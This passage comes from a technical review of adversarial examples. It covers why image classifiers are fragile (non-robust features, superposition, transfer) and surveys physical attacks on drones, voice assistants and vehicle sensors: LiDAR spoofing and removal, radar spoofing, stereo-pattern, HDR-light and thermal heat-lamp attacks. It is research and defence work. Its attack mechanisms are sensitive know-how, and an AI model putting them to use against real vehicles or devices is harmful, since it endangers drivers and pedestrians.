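One possible flaw is that a perturbation might slightly strengthen visible features of the target class. A second version of the experiment addresses this by using the original class to set the target, so that every dog, for example, is relabelled "ship". A network that learned from the dogs' visible features would call the dogs in the test set ships and score below chance, but the network trained on this data scored 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got similar results.

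| Training images and labels | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target fixed by original class | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed two overlapping classes of normally distributed data, and traced the fragility to a mismatch between two measures of distance. The best classifier weights each reading by its mean divided by its variance, so it relies heavily on readings that vary little, while the limit on the attacker's changes is the same for every reading. Suppose one reading averages 1.0 for the positive class and −1.0 for the negative, with a standard deviation of 1.0, and another averages ±0.1 with a standard deviation of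 0.05. The best classifier gives the second reading 40 times the weight of the first and is right 98.7% of the time. An attacker who can shift each reading by 0.2 cuts that to 8%. The same attack would reduce the accuracy of a classifier that used only the first reading from 84% to 79%. Unlike the worked example with weak readings, which needed thousands of inputs, this one needs only a single very precise reading whose class averages are close together.

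A companion experiment has replicated less well. Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the training set, using a network that had undergone adversarial training (training on attacked inputs). For each photograph in the set, they adjusted an unrelated photograph until this network's last internal layer responded to it as it did to the original. A new network trained in the ordinary way on the adjusted images was accurate and partly robust, which suggested that the fragility comes from the data. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the new network kept 42.2% accuracy against changes of up to 3 on the 0-to-255 scale. Against changes of up to 8, it kept only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network.

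Crawford and colleagues then used the same method to extract images from the new network. These images resembled those from an ordinary network, so the new network had apparently learned fragile features from supposedly robust images. A training set therefore doesn't determine which features a network will learn from it.

### What survives the objections

An attack doesn't have to use features that predict anything. Ilyas and colleagues concede this in a footnote, which mentions adversarial examples that Preetum Nakkiran built to avoid non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues used his method to compute perturbations that fooled one network but didn't change the answers of other networks with the same design, trained from different random starting parameters. A network trained on these images and their target labels scored 11.3% on normal photographs when the targets were random and 7.8%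 when they were fixed. Such perturbations contain almost nothing that belongs to the target class. Crawford and colleagues call them adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one set of parameters.

One experiment estimated how common bugs are by attacking a network in the usual way and showing each successful adversarial example to four retrained copies. It measured how far the copies' combined output moved, as a fraction of the usual gap between images of the two classes. When changes were limited to 1 out of 255, 64% of the successful attacks moved the copies by less than a tenth of that gap. The share fell to 40% at a limit of 3, 15% at 5 and 0.2% at 8. So bugs account for many of the smallest successful attacks on this network, but almost none at 8, the limit that most CIFAR-10 experiments use.

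The two kinds also respond differently to a change in training. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network so that small changes to its parameters do not raise the loss much. It cut the share of near-bugs at a budget of 1 from 64% to 28%, but the average change needed to manipulate features that the copies shared stayed at about 3 out of 255. Adversarial training raised that average to about 13. This is good evidence that the distinction is real, although Crawford and colleagues think attacks probably lie on a spectrum between the two.

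Their measure treats an attack as using features of the data if it fools copies of a network with the same design and training method, but those copies could share a quirk that comes from the method. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) give reason to worry about this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They made image sets that contained only robust or only non-robust features, extracted from networks trained with labels. They then trained new networks on these sets without labels, by matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, or removing noise. Finally, they fitted a simple linear classifier to each network's internal responses and compared its accuracy with what the same method achieved on normal images.

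On CIFAR-10, robust features gave at least 79% of the normal accuracy under every method. Non-robust features did well with ordinary labelled training but gave only 31% of the normal accuracy under the worst of the other methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning and not "real" features. That is a stricter standard for a real feature than Ilyas and colleagues used. A faint pattern can separate cats from dogs even if a network that learns to fill in hidden patches has no particular reason to keep it. The claim that such features belong to the data alone, regardless of what learns from it, does not hold. The relabelling result still stands, since nobody disputes that the perturbations predict the labels of unaltered photographs.

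Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argue in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many non-robust features respond to small parts of visible patterns, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than to unrelated statistical accidents. They trained networks on relabelled images, as in the experiment above, and tested them on images built to contain only robust features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than chance. With nine ImageNet classes and fixed targets, where visible features point to the wrong answer, accuracy was still 22% to 24%, against a chance level of 11%. On CIFAR-10 it was 11% to 14% against 10%, which is much weaker support.

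### Storing more concepts than there are dimensions

The second explanation starts with how a network stores the features it uses, which the idea of non-robust features doesn't describe. A layer represents an input as a list of numbers, and many researchers think of each concept as a direction in the space of those lists. A layer with m numbers has room for only m directions at right angles to each other. If it represents more concepts than that, some directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

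Suppose a network has to keep track of evidence for a stop sign, a yield sign, a tree and a lorry, but has only two numbers in which to do it. It can store

$$p = \mathrm{stop} - \mathrm{tree}, \qquad q = \mathrm{yield} - \mathrm{lorry}.$$

The four concepts now point right, up, left and down in a plane. This loses very little if pictures rarely contain strong evidence for both a stop sign and a tree, because a positive p means a stop sign and a negative p means a tree. Suppose a picture has 1.0 units of evidence for a stop sign and 0.8 for a yield sign, which has a similar pole and background. The network stores (1.0, 0.8) and answers "stop". If an attacker adds 0.3 units of evidence for a tree, the stored numbers become (0.7, 0.8) and the answer changes to "yield", although the picture still contains more evidence for a stop sign than for anything else. If the network stored four numbers,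 one for each concept, the added evidence would not have changed the answer.

In general, if concept i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with directions of length 1, a network that reads concept j along its own direction gets

$$a_j + \sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The sum is called interference. It stays small on benign inputs because few concepts are present at once. An attacker can make it large by adding a little of every overlapping concept, each with the sign that does the most harm, so the linear argument also applies inside the network.

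The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why overlap does so little harm in normal use. In its example, two concepts share a single number. If the network can replace negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU, it can recover both concepts almost perfectly when each is rare. No purely linear method can recover more than half of the variation in each. Ordinary training measures average error, so it barely penalizes an arrangement that fails only on unnatural combinations.

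Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether changing superposition, the storage of more features than a network has dimensions, changes vulnerability to attack, and vice versa. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and reconstruct all 100. Making the features rarer in the training data led the networks to store more of them, with more overlap. Across 30 networks, vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where features were stored in exactly opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and ordinary networks had about twice the average interference between features of robust ones.

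Nobody knows the full list of features in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used an indirect measure. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a layer's responses from a few active components at a time, on ResNet18 classifiers of differing robustness. The autoencoders reconstructed the more robust classifiers' responses better. Attacks by projected gradient descent also raised the number of active components in the last stage from 126 to 351, although the single-step fast gradient sign method hardly changed it. Both results fit the theory, but a robust classifier may keep less information about each image, which would make its responses easier to reconstruct whether or not its features overlap less. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not alter superposition directly in ResNet18, so they could not measure how much of its vulnerability superposition causes.

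*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that adversarial training did not always reduce superposition. When the task was simple and the network had spare capacity, adversarial training could increase the number of features instead. Robustness therefore does not always come with low superposition, even if it does in the toy networks.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect the effect to non-robust features. He used the same kind of toy network but made 30 of the 100 features strong, with values up to 6, and 70 weak, with values up to 0.2, to represent non-robust features. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at every level of rarity he tried, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels. This result is nearly built into the design. On his settings the attacker's budget is about 1, roughly five times the largest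 value a weak feature can take, so a network trained against that attacker gains almost nothing by storing the weak features. The experiment shows how dropping fragile features could reduce overlap, but it is much weaker evidence that the features of photographs divide so neatly into strong and weak.

### Predicting attacks from the geometry

Stevinson and colleagues made the theory more precise by calculating which perturbation should work. In their artificial task, each class has its own group of inputs, and the correct answer is the class whose inputs have the largest total. A linear network compresses all the inputs into fewer numbers than there are classes and then has to pick the winner. If W is the matrix that does the compressing, and w_j and w_k are the directions along which the network reads classes j and k, the perturbation that most favours k over j is

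$$\delta \propto W^{\top}(w_k - w_j).$$

The attacks found by projected gradient descent pointed almost exactly in the predicted direction. Their cosine similarity with the prediction, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10, and 0.92 with 90 in 30. Random directions scored 0.00. The close match is partly expected, because the formula for the prediction is the gradient of the difference between the two class scores in a linear network, and projected gradient descent follows gradients. The result without compression is more informative. With as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

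Stevinson and colleagues next tested vision transformers, a common design for image classifiers, with a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", much as the overlaps between class directions predicted. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had 10, one for each class. The 2-dimensional layer also cut accuracy on normal images from 89% to 59%, so the strong correlation comes from a badly damaged classifier.

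Weight decay, a routine penalty on large parameters, can also cause overlap, as narrow layers do. It reduced the number of dimensions that a transformer used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Many ordinary classifiers have narrow layers by design. ResNet-18, for example, computes its scores for ImageNet's 1,000 classes from 512 numbers.

Stevinson and colleagues say superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary, and their results with transformers support this. Attacks still succeeded when the models had 10 dimensions for 10 classes, and in that setting overlap between the class directions explained little about the attacks. Overlap in earlier layers might explain the rest, but their main experiments covered only the last layer.

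### Why attacks transfer between models

Tsipras and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples transfer because models trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the relabelled images with fixed targets, all made with a ResNet-50. The designs that classified normal photographs most accurately after this training were also the ones that, when trained normally, were fooled most often by attacks on the ResNet-50. Five designs are a small sample, but the result links the transfer of attacks to what models learn from the relabelled images. Models also learned nothing from perturbations that did not transfer, which supports the same link.

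Stevinson and colleagues explain the transfer of attacks between networks by how the networks store concepts. A network performs best when it arranges concepts so that those that often occur together interfere as little as possible. When the inputs in their artificial task were independent, networks that started from different random parameters arranged the classes differently, and attacks transferred only 5% of the time. Linking the inputs in pairs raised the rate to 33%. Linking all the classes in a ring, so that neighbours often occurred together, forced nearly the same arrangement on every network and raised the rate to 98%. Rotating an entire arrangement does not change the best perturbation, which depends only on the angles between the directions that represent the classes.

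Both explanations predict that transfer depends on how similarly the networks were trained, and Li and colleagues found that it does. Attacks transferred easily among three different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. Springer and colleagues add that robust classifiers are better sources of transferable attacks than ordinary ones, presumably because a perturbation has to change something substantial to fool them. Keeping a model's parameters secret therefore gives a developer limited protection if the training data and method are easy to copy.

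### How much of the input space a class covers

Salvatore and colleagues looked at the problem from the input side. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they start from an image of random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples spread over. One estimate, the participation ratio, is

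$$\frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where the λs are the amounts of variation along the samples' main axes. It equals 1 if all the variation lies along one axis, and 3,072 if a set of CIFAR-10-sized images varies equally along every axis.

By the participation ratio, the images an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigns to a class span about 3,060 dimensions, while natural images of a class span about 10. A different estimate, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gives at least 500 dimensions for the network's class and about 20 for natural images. The gap is not limited to small images or labelled training. For CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, the participation ratio exceeded 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, and a caption of random letters gave about the same figure as "a photo of a bedroom".

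Salvatore and colleagues predicted that robust networks would have lower-dimensional classes and that images would lie further from those classes, because a set that extends in nearly every direction should lie close to any point. Both predictions held across 18 networks. The participation ratio fell to about 250 for the most robust networks, still far above the figure for natural images. In a few of the lowest-dimensional classes, noise that the researchers pushed towards "horse" or "dog" began to look like the animal, whereas for ordinary networks it still looked like noise.

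The correlation is clear, but the causal claim is doubtful. If a network needs only a tiny change to classify a noise image as a cat, the samples will stay almost as varied as the original noise, and their dimension will be near the maximum. High dimension and short distance are then nearly the same measurement. Also, none of the 18 networks was trained to have low-dimensional classes, so adversarial training may have caused both the robustness and the lower dimension.

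The comparison with people is also uneven. The images a person would call a dog include drawings, as well as photographs with faint noise in every pixel, and the noise alone extends that set in all 3,072 directions. A collection of natural photographs contains far less variation.

The geometry alone also can't explain why errors lie so close to real photographs. In a simplified calculation with ellipsoids, Salvatore and colleagues show that the average squared distance from a random image to a class drops from about 500 to about 50 as the class goes from few dimensions to all 3,072. That is still much larger than the squared length of a change of 8 out of 255 to every value, which is only 3.

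Salvatore and colleagues argue that the dimension of the network's class matters, not the number of input values. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* reports that attacks become easier as the number of input values grows, in both ordinary and robust designs. The two findings are compatible if classes in ordinary networks expand to fill the available input space, as the CLIP figures suggest.

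### Where the accounts agree and conflict

Photographs contain faint patterns that predict their labels, and ordinary training rewards a network for using them. The network has to store these patterns alongside everything else in a limited number of dimensions, so they overlap. A classifier that responds to so many faint patterns will accept a huge range of images that no camera would produce, which the manifold measurements detect.

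The accounts conflict when someone presents either as the main explanation. The vulnerability in the example of ten thousand weak readings doesn't require superposition, because the best classifier for them computes a single total. The vulnerability in the artificial task that Stevinson and colleagues used doesn't require non-robust features of the kind that Ilyas and colleagues describe, because every input correctly indicates its own class and a wide enough network resists attack completely. Together, these constructed cases show that neither cause is necessary. Gorton and Lewis seriously consider that superposition may be the primary cause, but their evidence from real classifiers is too indirect to support that.

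Researchers also disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues think it depends on the data and the attacker's budget, while Stevinson and colleagues think the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what its direction overlaps with. "Robust" training sets have not produced very robust networks, which partly supports the second view. If fragility came only from how networks store features, wider layers and less compression would solve it, but a feature that an attacker can reverse in the data stays dangerous however the network stores it.

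### From photographs to LiDAR, radar and sound

None of these experiments used LiDAR, radar or audio, so their percentages should not be applied to such data. The definitions can still be used, because they do not depend on light or pixels. The relabelling experiment would also work on other sensors, by perturbing recordings towards target labels, training a new model on the relabelled recordings, and testing it on unaltered ones. If the new model did better than chance, the recordings would contain non-robust features too.

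The set Δ of permitted changes would have to depend on the sensor. A LiDAR feature such as "a dense cluster of points at the height of a car" might remain useful after a tiny shift in every distance but not after an attacker adds a few dozen false points. A list of a model's non-robust features under the per-pixel budget is therefore a poor guide to which features are fragile under a sensor attack. Superposition depends more on the model than on the sensor. A radar model that sorts objects into five classes using hundreds of internal numbers can keep its class directions separate, though features may still overlap in its earlier layers.

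Crawford and colleagues applied small rotations, crops, flips and colour changes to finished adversarial images. Images made with ordinary projected gradient descent, with changes of up to 16 out of 255, kept their false label 95% of the time. When the attack was built not to transfer to other networks, 86% of the images went back to their correct label. Moving a camera slightly has similar effects, so an attack that has to pass through a real sensor will probably need to manipulate features that other networks share. Such an attack is also more likely to work on another manufacturer's model if that model was trained on similar data in a similar way.

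## Laboratory experiments on sensors

An attack through a sensor can work without exploiting anything the model has learned. If sound shakes a drone's gyroscope so that it reports a false rotation, a flight controller that corrects for the rotation is working as designed, and a better-trained controller would do the same. The networks in the relabelling experiments, by contrast, gave wrong answers about pictures that any person could read. As a rough test, if an attentive person given the sensor's output would make the same mistake as the model, the error arose before the model.

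### Why software accepts false readings

In 2018 the computer scientists Kevin Fu and Wenyuan Xu explained in general terms why such attacks work. A drone's program receives the gyroscope's reading as a signed integer many times a second. That integer measures rotation only if nothing else moves the part inside the sensor, which the program cannot check. Fu and Xu call attacks that exploit this weakness transduction attacks. In one of their examples, radio waves disturbed the signal from a thermocouple, a simple electrical thermometer, and the software displayed −1,409°F, which is 527 kelvins below absolute zero.

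Fu and Xu argue that ordinary security tools act too late in the chain. A secure processor will put a valid signature on a false reading, and searching the program for bugs finds nothing because the program is correct. Engineers who design for faults come closer to solving the problem, but they assume each part will fail with some probability, which an attacker can choose. Fu and Xu want systems that stay safe when a sensor is wrong, and sensors that pass on more evidence, such as the frequencies present in the raw signal, so that software can check each reading.

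Checking sensor data for anomalies is difficult even without an attacker. The US weather agency NOAA found that its anomaly detector had thrown out good data from a temperature sensor in Alaska, where the climate had changed faster than the detector allowed for.

### Sound in motion sensors, light in microphones

A steady push moves the tiny mass in a motion sensor slightly against its springs. A force of the same strength that alternates at the resonant frequency can move it up to about Q times as far, where Q is larger when the springs lose less energy in each swing. Fairly modest sound at that frequency can therefore produce a larger signal than real motion. Aliasing can then turn the fast vibration into a slow drift or a constant offset. The false signal then looks like movement, and no later filter can separate the two.

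Yunmok Son and colleagues (2015), in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, tested 15 models of gyroscope and found seven that resonated at frequencies an ordinary speaker could produce. With a speaker fixed to the drone, one of their two target drones crashed in all 20 trials. Timothy Trippel and colleagues (2017), in *WALNUT*, used sound to distort the output of 15 out of 20 accelerometer models, and could make 13 of them report values the researchers chose. In one demonstration, a music file playing on a phone controlled the phone's own accelerometer, and through it a toy car. An attacker using this method needs a way to get the file played, but no equipment near the victim.

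One manufacturer responded with advice on how to mount the circuit board so that the board's own vibrations would stay above the sensor's resonant frequency. This mechanical remedy is strong evidence that the flaw had nothing to do with machine learning.

Microphones have a different weakness. An ideal amplifier multiplies its input by a constant, but a real one also adds a little of the input squared. When the input contains two tones, squaring it produces their product, and

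$$2\cos(at)\cos(bt) = \cos((a-b)t) + \cos((a+b)t).$$

Two tones too high for people to hear can create a third tone in the range of speech, at the difference between their frequencies. According to Fu and Xu, an attack based on this principle, called DolphinAttack, worked on Siri, Alexa and an Audi's voice-controlled navigation system.

In *Light Commands*, Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues (2020) used light instead of sound to control voice assistants from as far as 110 metres away. Small microphones also respond to light, so a beam whose brightness rises and falls like a voice produces much the same electrical signal as the voice. The speech-recognition models correctly transcribed commands that nobody had spoken. The attack worked only when the beam had a clear path to the microphone's opening.

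### False returns in LiDAR and radar

To place a false LiDAR point at a chosen distance, an attacker has to time the pulse correctly. *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) says this requires knowing the frequency of the sensor's laser and the timing of its pulses in advance, and notes that the attacks known at the time could add only a limited number of points.

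In the first security study of LiDAR perception for autonomous vehicles, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) found that their attack needed both false sensor readings and a weakness in the model. They tried to make a false obstacle appear just in front of the victim vehicle. Injecting points blindly failed because the object detector did not classify them as an obstacle. When they searched for arrangements of points to which the detector was especially sensitive, the success rate rose to about 75%.

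Removing an object is easier in one respect, because many LiDARs keep only the strongest return from each direction, so a strong false pulse replaces the true echo. In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023) made the resulting points appear so close to the sensor that the software discarded them, as it routinely does with very near returns. They reported a 92.7% success rate at removing 90% of an obstacle's points. The model never receives the obstacle's outline, and a person looking at the same point cloud would not find it either.

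Newer sensors have two features that interfere with this. The first, timing randomisation, varies when each pulse leaves. Suppose an attacker aims for a point at 15 metres, which means a delay of 100 nanoseconds, and the sensor's firing time shifts unpredictably by up to 100 nanoseconds either way. The false points then scatter between 0 and 30 metres instead of forming the flat back of a lorry. Timing randomisation does not stop removal attacks, which only need the true points to disappear, wherever the false ones land. The second feature, pulse fingerprinting, counters both kinds of attack. The sensor gives its outgoing light a signature, such as a particular gap between two pulses, and ignores returns that lack it.

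Takami Sato and colleagues (2024) tested nine LiDAR models from both generations in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*. Timing randomisation largely prevented them from injecting a chosen shape, but they could still remove objects from the data of sensors with randomised timing by sending a rapid stream of unsynchronised pulses. Randomisation alone is therefore not an adequate defence, and the unsynchronised attack needs less knowledge of the sensor than the attacks that randomisation stops. Fingerprinting was a stronger obstacle than randomisation. Much of the earlier literature relied on a single older model, so its success rates are weak evidence about newer sensors.

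The experiments above took place in fairly controlled settings, whereas an attack on the road has to keep a laser on a small moving target. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle at High Speed and Long Distance* (2025), Sato and colleagues built a system that finds the LiDAR on an approaching vehicle and keeps the laser on it. They attacked from up to 110 metres away and at vehicle speeds of 60 km/h. The attack removed objects from the LiDAR data at least 96% of the time, down to the braking distance of 20 metres. A modified version also worked on sensors with fingerprinting, but the attacker had to know the sensor's scan timing, so fingerprinting makes an attack harder without ruling it out. The equipment is also far more elaborate than a speaker or a lamp, and the attacker needs a clear view of the car throughout.

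*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) uses flat mirrors placed in the scene instead of a laser. A mirror deflects the LiDAR's pulse towards another object, but the sensor plots each echo in the direction it fired the pulse, so the object appears behind the mirror. If the deflected pulse hits nothing, the sensor may record no point. Randomised timing and fingerprints should not help against this attack, because the returning light is the sensor's own.

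**Radar** differs in detail more than in principle. If the transmitted frequency rises at a rate S and c is the speed of light, an object at distance R produces a frequency difference of

$$f = \frac{2RS}{c}.$$

An attacker who receives the sweep and sends it back with an extra delay τ makes an object appear cτ/2 farther away than the attacker's own device. Shifting the frequency of the returned signal changes the apparent distance, and varying it from sweep to sweep changes the apparent speed. A signal that rises at the wrong rate gives no steady frequency difference and mostly spreads into noise, which can hide real objects but not create a convincing false one. David Hunt and colleagues (2024) showed in *MadRadar* that an attacker need not know the rate beforehand. Their system listened to an unfamiliar radar, estimated its sweep, and then added, hid or moved objects in its output.

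### Repeating patterns and stereo depth

A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions and finds the same detail in both. If the detail shifts by d pixels between the pictures, its distance is

$$Z = \frac{FB}{d},$$

where F is the focal length in pixels and B is the gap between the lenses. With F = 700 and B = 0.12 metres, a shift of 12 pixels means 7 metres.

The difficulty is finding the same detail. *DepthVanish* (2025) describes what happens on a repeating surface. If C(x, d) is the mismatch between a pixel x and its candidate partner d pixels away, and the pattern repeats every s pixels, then

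$$C(x, d) \approx C(x, d+ns)$$

for any whole number n. Suppose the object at 7 metres has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels. Shifts of 8, 12 and 16 pixels now fit almost equally well, and they correspond to 10.5, 7 and 5.25 metres. The consequences are worse farther away. In the same camera an error of one pixel is worth about 0.6 metres at 7 metres, but 7 metres at 21.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used such patterns to control the distance that stereo cameras assign to real obstacles. On a ZED2, a popular commercial camera, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or up to 12 metres nearer than it was. In a driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular autonomous-driving framework. They also demonstrated the attack at speeds of up to 40 km/h, but only in the CARLA simulator.

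The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the perception system judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was. The attacker needs no access to the camera or its software, and the pattern does not have to cover the whole scene. Fences and other regular structures can cause the same error without an attacker.

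Two of the affected methods, BM and SGBM, do not learn from data. They compare patches of the two pictures using a fixed formula and choose the best match. They have no non-robust features or crowded layers, so these cannot explain their failure. Three deep networks and a model that combines stereo with LiDAR had a similar weakness, presumably because they also have to match details between the two pictures.

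Repetition alone doesn't determine which wrong distance the system estimates, though. In *DepthVanish*, a plain repeated patch at 7 metres produced an estimate of 7.1 metres, and the attack needed a more carefully designed pattern. Bhupathiraju and colleagues attribute the control they achieved to how the cameras sample the scene into pixels and to the calibration that aligns the two pictures. These steps probably introduce tiny differences between matches that would otherwise be equally good. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) searched over kinds of visual pattern, without tuning individual pixels, and found repeated blocks among the three most important. In its road test, a ground vehicle approached the patches and stopped 2 metres away. The vehicle had no LiDAR, so the researchers had to calculate the reference distances from stereo pictures too, using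 distinctive colours to make the matching reliable.

Light can cause a similar error. *DoubleStar* (2021) used two bright sources to create spots of glare in both images from a stereo camera. The matching algorithm, which cannot recognise glare as a person would, paired spots from different sources and so detected a nearby obstacle where there was none.

Existing defences had not worked. Rampazzi, who led the stereo research, told the university that her team tries to repair the root cause "instead of just adding more data on it". The repair uses similarity scores to detect when several distances fit almost equally well, then suppresses the false depth.

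### Processing inside the camera

Two more attacks from 2026 exploit the processing a camera does between collecting light and producing a picture. The first concerns high dynamic range (HDR), the feature that lets a phone show a dark room and a bright window in one photograph. Many HDR cameras take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them. Suppose a wall delivers 2 units of light per millisecond. A 1-millisecond exposure records 2 units and a 16-millisecond exposure records 32, so both imply the same brightness. If a flash adds 64 units during the long exposure only, that exposure implies 6 units per millisecond, while the short one still implies 2. The merging software then has two conflicting brightness values for the same wall, and its output depends on the manufacturer's code.

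In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) aimed pulsed light at seven cameras from 2 metres away in a dim room. The attack requires a line of sight to the camera, but not access to it or exact synchronisation with it. The researchers compared the results with those from steady light of the same measured strength and from light that flashed at random frequencies. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half the frames were at least 80% darker than under steady light, and a quarter were at least 80% darker than under random flashing. On a Wyze security camera, about a third of the frames were at least 80% darker in each comparison. Of the four other HDR cameras, only one darkened severely, and only compared with random flashing, while some became brighter.

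These rates are less alarming than they sound because they are measured against a lit scene. The Wyze picture had a median brightness of 11.2 with no attack light, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under pulsed light, so the pulses left a dark picture about as dark as before. The camera without HDR also complicates the explanation, since 27% of its frames lost at least half their brightness relative to steady light, although only 1% lost 80%. The Wyze camera's reaction is more convincing. It switched on its spotlight or infrared mode in all ten trials with pulsed light and in none of the twenty control trials.

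Domeke and colleagues also tested a comma 3X, a device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot, in a parked car with the light 3 metres in front of the camera. OpenPilot normally displayed a green path, or a red one when an object stood in the way, but under pulsed light it displayed neither. In the recorded video, the area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23 of 100 frames, whereas a speed-limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter amid the glare. Domeke and colleagues do not infer that detection or braking failed, and the test could not have shown such a failure because the car was parked.

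The attack is much weaker at a distance and in daylight. In simulation, its effect fell sharply beyond about 10 metres, and by day it stayed below about 8% even at the closest settings. *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* had reported similar limits for blinding a camera with LEDs, which works only within a few metres and in the dark. To counter the attack, Domeke and colleagues discarded the exposure that differed from the rest before merging. This cut the median brightness error from 60% to 13% in synthetic night scenes, where the corruption always affected the long exposure.

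**Thermal cameras** have to compress a much wider range. They record heat on a scale of up to 65,536 levels, and the software reduces it to 256. The usual method stops the commonest temperatures from taking up too much of the output. If no temperature is common enough for the limit to apply, the method turns into a simple stretch from the coldest to the hottest point in view:

$$I_{\text{out}} = \alpha\,\frac{I - I_{\min}}{I_{\max} - I_{\min}}\times 255,$$

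with α a constant for the camera. Take α = 1 and a scene that runs from 7,000 to 7,500, with a pedestrian at 7,400. The pedestrian comes out at 204, nearly white. Now add a heat source at 12,000. The pedestrian is as warm as before but comes out at 20, nearly black.

*The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) reports that a heat lamp 2 metres from the camera cut a pedestrian's brightness in the picture by 91%. At 20 metres the cut was still 50%, and the positions of the lamp and the pedestrian in the picture made no difference. The attacker needs to put a heat source somewhere in the camera's view and know roughly how the camera processes its pictures, which is often explained in manuals. The attacker does not need access to the camera or the detection model, and people cannot see the radiation.

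Bhupathiraju and colleagues then mounted three thermal cameras on a car and drove at 40 km/h from 50 metres away towards a pedestrian standing beside the lamp. With a FLIR Boson camera, all three detection models missed the pedestrian every time. With an InfiRay T2S they missed between 93% and 100% of the time, and with an XK-C130, which has its own undisclosed processing, between 43% and 78%. For their night-time tests at a crossing, the researchers had set the Boson's limit high enough to trigger the simple stretch, to imitate a scene with widely varying temperatures. Such scenes are common. At one typical setting, between 19% and 61% of the images in three public datasets would have met the condition for the simple stretch.

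The same cameras have a second vulnerability because they recalibrate themselves every few minutes. The software estimates each pixel's steady error and subtracts it from later pictures. If a hot object stays in view during the estimate and then disappears, the software keeps subtracting its heat, which leaves a dark patch in the object's shape. After exposure to a heat source shaped like a person, the cameras on the moving car produced false pedestrians over a 500-metre drive. The success rate was at least 91.8% for the T2S, 83.6% for the XK-C130 and 55.1% for the Boson.

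The main difficulty is getting the source close enough to the camera. It had to be half a metre from two of the cameras and 3 metres from the Boson, near the moment of calibration and in most cases for many seconds. The researchers suggest attacking during a stop at traffic lights and give a formula for the chance of success. For a two-minute stop and a camera that recalibrates every minute, the formula gives 83% for a 15-second exposure but 133% for a 30-second one. Since the result can exceed 100%, it is not a probability, and the practical odds remain unknown.

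A third effect comes from reflections inside the lens, which put a ghost image of a hot object on the opposite side of the picture. In thermal lenses the ghost keeps the object's shape, and a human-shaped heat source at 2 metres fooled all three detectors every time when the Boson camera was stationary. When the camera moved at 2.5 km/h, the success rates fell to 76%, 28% and 24%.

### Lenses, films and infrared light

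Some attackers could reach the camera itself. A model that uses a single camera has no second picture to compare, so it has to infer distance from cues such as size. In a camera with focal length F, an object of height H at distance Z has an image of height FH/Z. A lens that magnifies by M increases this to MFH/Z, the image height of the same object at distance Z/M. With 20% magnification, a car 12 metres away appears the same size as it would at 10 metres. In *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024) develop this into an attack that puts lenses on a vehicle's camera, using one kind to make objects seem closer and another to make them seem farther away. A person who saw only the picture might well misjudge the distance too, although the wrong size of the rest of the scene would be a clue.

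In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Juncheng Li, Frank Schmidt and Zico Kolter (2019) put a mostly transparent sticker over a camera lens and left the scene untouched. The sticker adds the same faint, blurred dots to every picture. They designed the dots to fool a particular image classifier, which then gave the wrong label they had chosen 49.6% of the time. To a person, the pictures look only a little smudged. The attacker needs access to both the lens and the classifier, and the sensor only passes the perturbation on to the classifier.

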